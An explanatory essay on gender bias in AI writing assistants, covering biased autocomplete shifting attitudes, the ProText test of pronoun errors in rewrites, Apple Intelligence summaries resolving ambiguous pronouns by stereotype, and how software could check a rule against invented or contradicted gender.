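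Hossain and colleagues cite the phone keyboard experiment as evidence that biased predictive text increased stereotypical content, but the pro-stereotypical suggestions in that experiment had no significant effect. The two studies differ in that a chat assistant can supply an entire argument for a career, while the keyboard supplied one word. The students' choices could also shift further toward the stereotype, since fewer than half of those who wrote alone had chosen a stereotypical job, while most of the story writers had already chosen a male character.

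The assistant told to ignore gender produced the lowest rate of stereotypical recommendations, 39 percent. But it still leaned towards male-dominated jobs, which students who used it recommended for 62 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women. Treating both groups alike was enough to lower the rate of stereotypical recommendations.

### From the text to the writer's opinions

Suggestions can also change what writers believe, or at least what they say they believe. According to Baumler and Daumé, Arnold and colleagues found in 2018 that people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text was skewed positive, and Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writers were more likely to argue for a particular view of social media when an assistant's suggestions favored it.

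A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, tested whether writers' own attitudes moved too, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested questions, and some used autocomplete that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the biased tool held attitudes closer to the position it favoured.

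Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their attitudes from changing. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than reading arguments did. The researchers think this is because people who use the suggestions write the biased view themselves, and psychologists have long known that arguing for a position can make a person more sympathetic to it.

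It is less clear that a pronoun could do the same. A writer who accepts "him" after "investor" has not argued for anything, and may not have thought about investors as a group. Stereotypes may also be harder to change than opinions about standardized testing, which Baumler and Daumé suggest is one reason their anti-stereotypical suggestions had a limited effect.

They also asked participants how warm, competent and conservative different groups seemed, and found no clear difference between those who had seen suggestions and those who had not. But this was a weak test of whether suggestions change stereotypes. Participants who saw suggestions had seen both kinds, so the effects could have cancelled out, and they had written only seven short stories. To test Van Pelt's worry that repeated suggestions might teach a woman to think of engineers as men, researchers would have to show people the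 same bias for weeks and then ask them about engineers.

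## Assistants that write whole drafts, rewrites and summaries

Short suggestions rarely need gendered pronouns, so Google could remove these pronouns from Smart Compose without making it much less useful. Newer assistants write complete emails, rewrite a user's draft in a different tone and summarise long conversations. These texts often have to mention the same person several times, so a ban on "he" and "she" would reduce the assistants' usefulness much more.

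### Why a pronoun filter suits long text badly

Suppose that 1 in 100 five-word suggestions contains a gendered pronoun. A 100-word email is as long as 20 such suggestions. If pronouns were spread at random, the chance that the email contained at least one would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

A filter that discarded any text with a gendered pronoun would therefore reject 18 percent of drafts. In practice, pronouns cluster in certain kinds of drafts. An email that moves a meeting to Thursday may contain none, while a reference for a former employee may contain ten, so the filter would block nearly all references but hardly any scheduling emails.

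Users also lose more when a system blocks a whole draft than when it blocks a suggestion. If Smart Compose suggests nothing, the user keeps typing and probably doesn't notice that anything is missing, but if an assistant returns a blank page when asked for a reference letter, the feature has failed.

The assistant could instead avoid gendered pronouns as it writes. Suppose a user asks for a more formal version of "Maria finished her report early, and she can help with yours." Repeating the name gives "Maria finished Maria's report early, and Maria can help with yours." Using "they" gives "Maria finished their report early, and they can help with yours", which sounds as though the report belonged to a group. A good model could rephrase one sentence to avoid the pronouns ("With the report finished early, Maria can help with yours"), but a page of such sentences would be stilted. Avoiding the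 pronouns would also be pointless, because the user had already supplied the right one.

To keep such pronouns while blocking the ones a model makes up, software has to compare the output with the input.

### What Gemini writes in Gmail

In January 2026, Google announced that Help Me Write, which drafts an email from a short instruction or polishes an existing one, would be free for everyone, starting with English-language users in the United States. AI Overviews, which summarise long email threads, became free at the same time. On 10 November, Google began extending both features to all adults with work or school accounts, but without personalised drafts (Google, 2026). Both are on by default, but users and administrators can turn them off.

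People seem to accept much of what the assistant writes. According to an internal Google figure reported by Fortune (2026), 70 percent of business users who tried Help Me Write in Gmail or Google Docs took Gemini's suggestion. The figure counts users, so it doesn't show how many drafts they accepted or how carefully they read them.

Neither Google's help pages for these features nor the two announcements state a policy on pronouns. Google may still have an internal rule, since it filtered Smart Compose for six months before the public heard about the filter. But a complete ban on gendered pronouns would be hard to hide in a tool that writes whole emails.

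One of Google's sample instructions, "Write an apology to my child's teacher for their absence," shows how easily a draft can add a gender. The model has to work out that the child was absent, not the teacher, and then mention the child in the apology. "I'm sorry that my son missed class" would sound natural, but it would be wrong for any parent writing about a daughter.

### Gendering and misgendering

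That mistake is an example of gendering, which means assigning a gender that the text doesn't specify. Misgendering means contradicting a gender that the text does specify, as when a parent writes "my daughter" and the assistant's draft refers to her as "he".

*ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a rule for rewriting and summarising. The output may keep the gender information in the input, use neutral pronouns or use no pronouns. It may not introduce a gendered pronoun that the input lacks, or change a gendered noun or pronoun to one of a different gender.

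A writer may use singular "they" because they don't know someone's gender or because it is that person's pronoun, and it may not be clear from the text which applies. The rule forbids a rewrite from changing "they" to "she" in either case. The change would assume a gender in the first case and misgender the person in the second.

### How ProText tests rewriting

Kotek and colleagues at Apple built a set of 640 short English texts to test the rule. They paid 100 native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write the texts, mostly in the style of messages, emails and notes. The texts average 66 words. Each has a main character, and the writer identifies this person by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a family relationship such as "husband". The texts refer to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or use no pronoun. In one, a colleague reports that the firefighter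 is ready for tomorrow's drill and that "she's got everything squared away".

This is closer to how people use assistants than earlier tests, in which a model predicts a single pronoun in a sentence template. The writers used slang, sarcasm, emojis and spelling mistakes. But Kotek and colleagues deliberately included more of the combinations they expected to cause errors, so an error rate on these texts doesn't estimate how often errors occur in ordinary mail.

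In late April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it more humorous, producing 2,560 rewrites in total.

When the input contained "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main character in fewer than 5 percent of cases. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she".

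One text describes a social worker's visit without giving the social worker's gender. Gemini's humorous version referred to "her presence" and "the nice lady". In another text, the writer calls a Mrs. Thompson "they" throughout and quotes a colleague who does the same. GPT-4o's journalistic version changed the writer's "they" to "she" but left the quotation unchanged, so one paragraph used two pronouns for the same person.

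Users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) generally thought ChatGPT's bias was more apparent when a prompt was vague or concerned gender or race.

### Gendering the writer

The models sometimes added a gender to the person who had written the text. A writer who had been caught hunting on national park land became "a local hunter" who "found himself" in a confrontation. Another writer, a customer at a barber's, became "he". When a writer mentioned a break-up with Emma, Gemini described Emma as "his partner". The models similarly assumed that a couple was a man and a woman when they described Eli Thompson, who was cooking for "the husband", as a woman.

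The journalistic prompt probably made this more common, because it changes "I" to a description such as "a local hunter", and a description often needs a pronoun later in the sentence. Gmail's buttons for making a draft more formal, friendlier or shorter can leave "I" unchanged, but a summary of an email thread has to replace it. If Sam writes "I'll be late because I have to pick up my car", a summary might read "Sam will be late because he has to pick up his car", even though nothing in the thread gives Sam's gender.

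These and other side effects, such as changing "salesperson" to "salesman", made up 2.2 percent of the data, and Kotek and colleagues left them out of their main error rates. One of their examples is debatable because Gemini replaced the neutral "Regina's spouse" with "Regina's husband", but the original text already referred to the spouse as "him", so the change added no information about gender.

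### Are titles and family words a fair test?

The models broke the rule most often for people identified by titles or family relationships, and least often for those identified by occupations. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced bias mainly for occupations, because the best-known tests use them, and that the improvement hasn't extended to other kinds of words.

Another explanation is that "husband" and "Mrs." already carry a gender. If a text mentions "my husband" without a pronoun and the rewrite uses "he", the rewrite has added a gendered pronoun, but most readers would consider it correct. Kotek and colleagues found fewer errors with neutral nouns than with gendered ones, which fits this explanation. In a blog post about the study, Kotek acknowledges that titles and family words may have stronger gender associations than occupations do.

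It would be fairer to compare occupations with neutral titles and family words, such as "Dr." and "spouse", which are both in the dataset. If models still added a gender more often to a spouse than to an accountant, it would be more plausible that developers have fixed only occupations.

### What the results say about newer models

Both models are old by December 2026 standards, and Google credits many of the Gmail features it introduced in January to Gemini 3. The *ProText* results therefore don't measure how often Gmail adds a gender today.

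Kotek writes that reviewers asked for more models and prompts, and is confident that more tests would give the same results. There is some reason to doubt this. GPT-5, for example, almost always declined to guess an author's gender in the study by Panda and colleagues. But rewriting is a harder test of whether a model avoids assuming gender, because the model can't decline to answer. It has to write a paragraph about the hunter and avoid "himself" without being told to. Running the 640 texts through current models would take little time and would give better evidence than either argument.

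### Choosing a person instead of a pronoun

Summaries can also make a mistake in the opposite direction, where the input supplies the pronoun and the model decides whom it describes. Suppose someone receives this message:

"The surgeon called the nurse because she was running late."

The "she" in the message could refer to the nurse or the surgeon, so either could be late. A summary that reads "Nurse running late; surgeon called" picks the nurse without any basis in the text. If changing "she" to "he" changed the summary to "Surgeon running late, called nurse", the model would be using a stereotype to decide who was late.

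A pronoun filter can't prevent this error, because neither summary contains a pronoun. Neither summary breaks the *ProText* rule on gendered words, either. The error is a factual one that attributes a female surgeon's delay to a nurse.

Giachino and colleagues found this pattern in Italian, and *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) found it in English. In the English study, some of the models' explanations for their choices cited rules of grammar, and all of those were wrong because the sentences were ambiguous.

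### The test of Apple's summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple's devices, summarises notifications, messages and emails. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested the model that writes these summaries, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the device. The test used more than 70,000 scenarios, each with two people in different professions and an ambiguous pronoun. The model linked the pronoun to one of the professions in 77 percent of summaries, and 67 percent of those summaries followed a gender stereotype.

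Multiplying the percentages gives the shares of all the summaries:

| What the summary did with the pronoun | Share of all summaries |
|---|---|
| Linked it to the stereotypical profession | 52% |
| Linked it to the other profession | 25% |
| Did not link it to either profession | 23% |

If the model had chosen between the two people at random, the first two rows would be about equal at 38 or 39 percent. So the model had two separate problems. It usually resolved an ambiguity it should have preserved, and it chose the stereotypical person twice as often as the other one.

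The 67 percent figure covers all the professions in the test, although AppleInsider describes it as the share of cases in which the model assumed that a doctor was a man.

According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the model's choices closely tracked the share of women in each US profession. This can make the guesses look reasonable. Suppose 90 percent of nurses and 30 percent of surgeons are women, and each is equally likely to be the one running late. If the message says "she", the probability that it means the nurse is

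0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

A model that always chose the nurse would be right three times out of four. But it would be wrong about every female surgeon who was late, and readers of the summary couldn't tell that the model had guessed. The summary "Surgeon called nurse about a delay" avoids these errors by keeping the ambiguity, and is just as short.

### How realistic was the test?

AI Forensics ran its scenarios through a custom app built with Apple's developer tools rather than collecting real notifications. According to AppleInsider, AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are synthetic and that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider considers this the biggest flaw in the research.

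The objection is a good one if the question is how often iPhone users see such mistakes. People writing to someone they know usually make clear whom they mean, and an earlier message may already have named the person who is late. Apple's notification feature may also give the model different instructions from the test app's. But the objection is weaker as a defence of the model, which responded consistently to ambiguous sentences across tens of thousands of scenarios.

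Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices, so even a rare kind of sentence can appear in many summaries. Suppose 200 million devices each produce one summary a day, and one message in 10,000 contains an ambiguous pronoun of this kind. At the rate in the test, about 15,400 summaries a day would attribute something to a particular person with no basis in the text. Some of those guesses would happen to be right.

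AI Forensics also compared Apple's model with Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of its size. Apple's model invented an association in 15 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for Google's, which suggests that a small model doesn't have to make such errors so often. But the comparison used 900 scenarios about other characteristics, such as religion and disability, so it doesn't show that Gemma would do better with the surgeon and the nurse.

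Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a response from Apple to the study. After earlier complaints about false summaries of news stories, Apple told the BBC that an update would make clearer which text was a summary, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple promises software update to address Apple Intelligence notification summary complaints*. Apple later turned off summaries for news apps, but not for personal messages. With a label, readers know that software wrote the summary, but they still can't tell from the label which of the two people was late. Apple has since introduced a third generation of its models, so the study's percentages may not apply to its newest devices.

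### How software could check the rule

The *ProText* rule could replace a pronoun filter because it allows a correct "she" and forbids an invented one. To check the rule, the software lists the people in the input and records any gender information about each. It then finds the same people in the output, records the gender information there, and compares the two records.

| Input | Output | Result |
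|---|---|---|
| "she" | "she", "they" or no pronoun | Allowed |
| "she" | "he" | Misgendering |
| No gender information | "they" or no pronoun | Allowed |
| No gender information | "he" or "she" | Gendering |
| Singular "they" | "he" or "she" | Forbidden |

A user who asks for a whole draft expects to wait longer than someone typing with Smart Compose, so there is more time for such a check. If the check finds a problem, the assistant can rewrite one sentence instead of discarding the whole email.

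A simple version would flag any gender that appears in the output but not in the input, without matching people between the two. That would catch the social worker's "nice lady" if the social worker were the only person in the text. But the original also refers to a grandmother as "her", so the simple version would find a female pronoun in the input and allow "nice lady".

Working out which person a pronoun refers to is harder than searching for gendered words. Kotek and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, to identify the pronouns each rewrite used for its main character. Compared with human labels, it found 73 percent of the feminine cases and 71 percent of the masculine ones. Its "no pronoun" labels were correct only 43 percent of the time, partly because many texts introduced a second person. The researchers checked all the model's labels by hand, which Google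 can't do with private email.

Suppose a checker of similar quality reviews 1,000 rewrites, 50 of which add a gender. If it finds 72 percent of those, it catches 36 and misses 14. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950, it raises about 48 false alarms, more than the number of real problems it catches. A newer model should do better. False alarms would also matter less if the assistant quietly rewrote the sentence instead of interrupting the user with a warning, although an unnecessary rewrite could replace a correct "she" with "they".

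### What counts as the input

A rewrite starts from text the user provides, but a new draft may start from only an instruction, such as "Write a reference for my former assistant, Sam." The rule against gendered pronouns would then forbid both "he" and "she" throughout the letter. The assistant could word the letter to avoid them, but it would be simpler to ask the user for Sam's pronoun. Asking isn't worthwhile in Smart Compose, where the answer would save only a few keystrokes, but in a reference one answer could determine ten pronouns.

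Help Me Write personalises drafts with details from a user's other emails and files, so an old message that calls Sam "she" could count as part of the input. The message would be useful evidence if it was about the same Sam and still correct. Gmail lets users see which emails and documents the assistant used, which can help them trace a surprising pronoun.

A developer also has to decide whether a name counts as gender information. Under a strict reading, "Maria will send her slides" breaks the rule if the input gives only Maria's name. Allowing pronouns based on names would make drafts more natural, but the assistant would again be guessing the gender of people called Andrea or Sam.

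### Changes that pass the check

The rule allows neutral pronouns everywhere, so a model could follow it and still treat people unequally. In some *ProText* rewrites, Gemini replaced "he" with neutral wording for a florist and a hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues saw such replacements only when the original pronoun went against the occupation's stereotype or the occupation had no strong stereotype.

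Suppose a tool rewrites 100 emails about nurses, 90 of whom are women. If it keeps every "she" and changes every "he" to "they", it breaks no rule, but the pronouns no longer show that any of the nurses are men. A developer could detect this by comparing how often the tool keeps pronouns that match the stereotype with how often it keeps those that go against it. A neutral pronoun can also hurt a transgender person who has asked people to use "he" or "she". Kotek and colleagues note this problem and would amend the rule for texts where it arises.

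Singular "they" can hide an error in which one person becomes several. One text said of a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, "They seem fine." Gemini's rewrite referred to "the Jacksons" instead. The verb "seem" is the same in both versions, and a check for gendered pronouns would not catch the error.

Summaries can name women and men differently even when every pronoun is right. In AI Forensics' test with 200 BBC headlines, Apple's model kept women's first names in 80 percent of summaries and men's in 69 percent. It more often referred to men by surname alone. According to The Decoder, research links this use of surnames to higher perceived status. The difference can be detected only by counting across many summaries, because no individual summary is wrong.

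The surgeon and nurse example needs a separate test. Software could summarise the message twice, once with "she" and once with "he", and compare who is running late in each summary. If the answer changes from the nurse to the surgeon, the model has relied on gender, and the assistant should use wording that leaves open who is late. This would roughly double the computation. The test would also have to exclude messages in which gender does identify the person. In "My sister called her husband because she was running late", changing "she" to "he" should change who is late.
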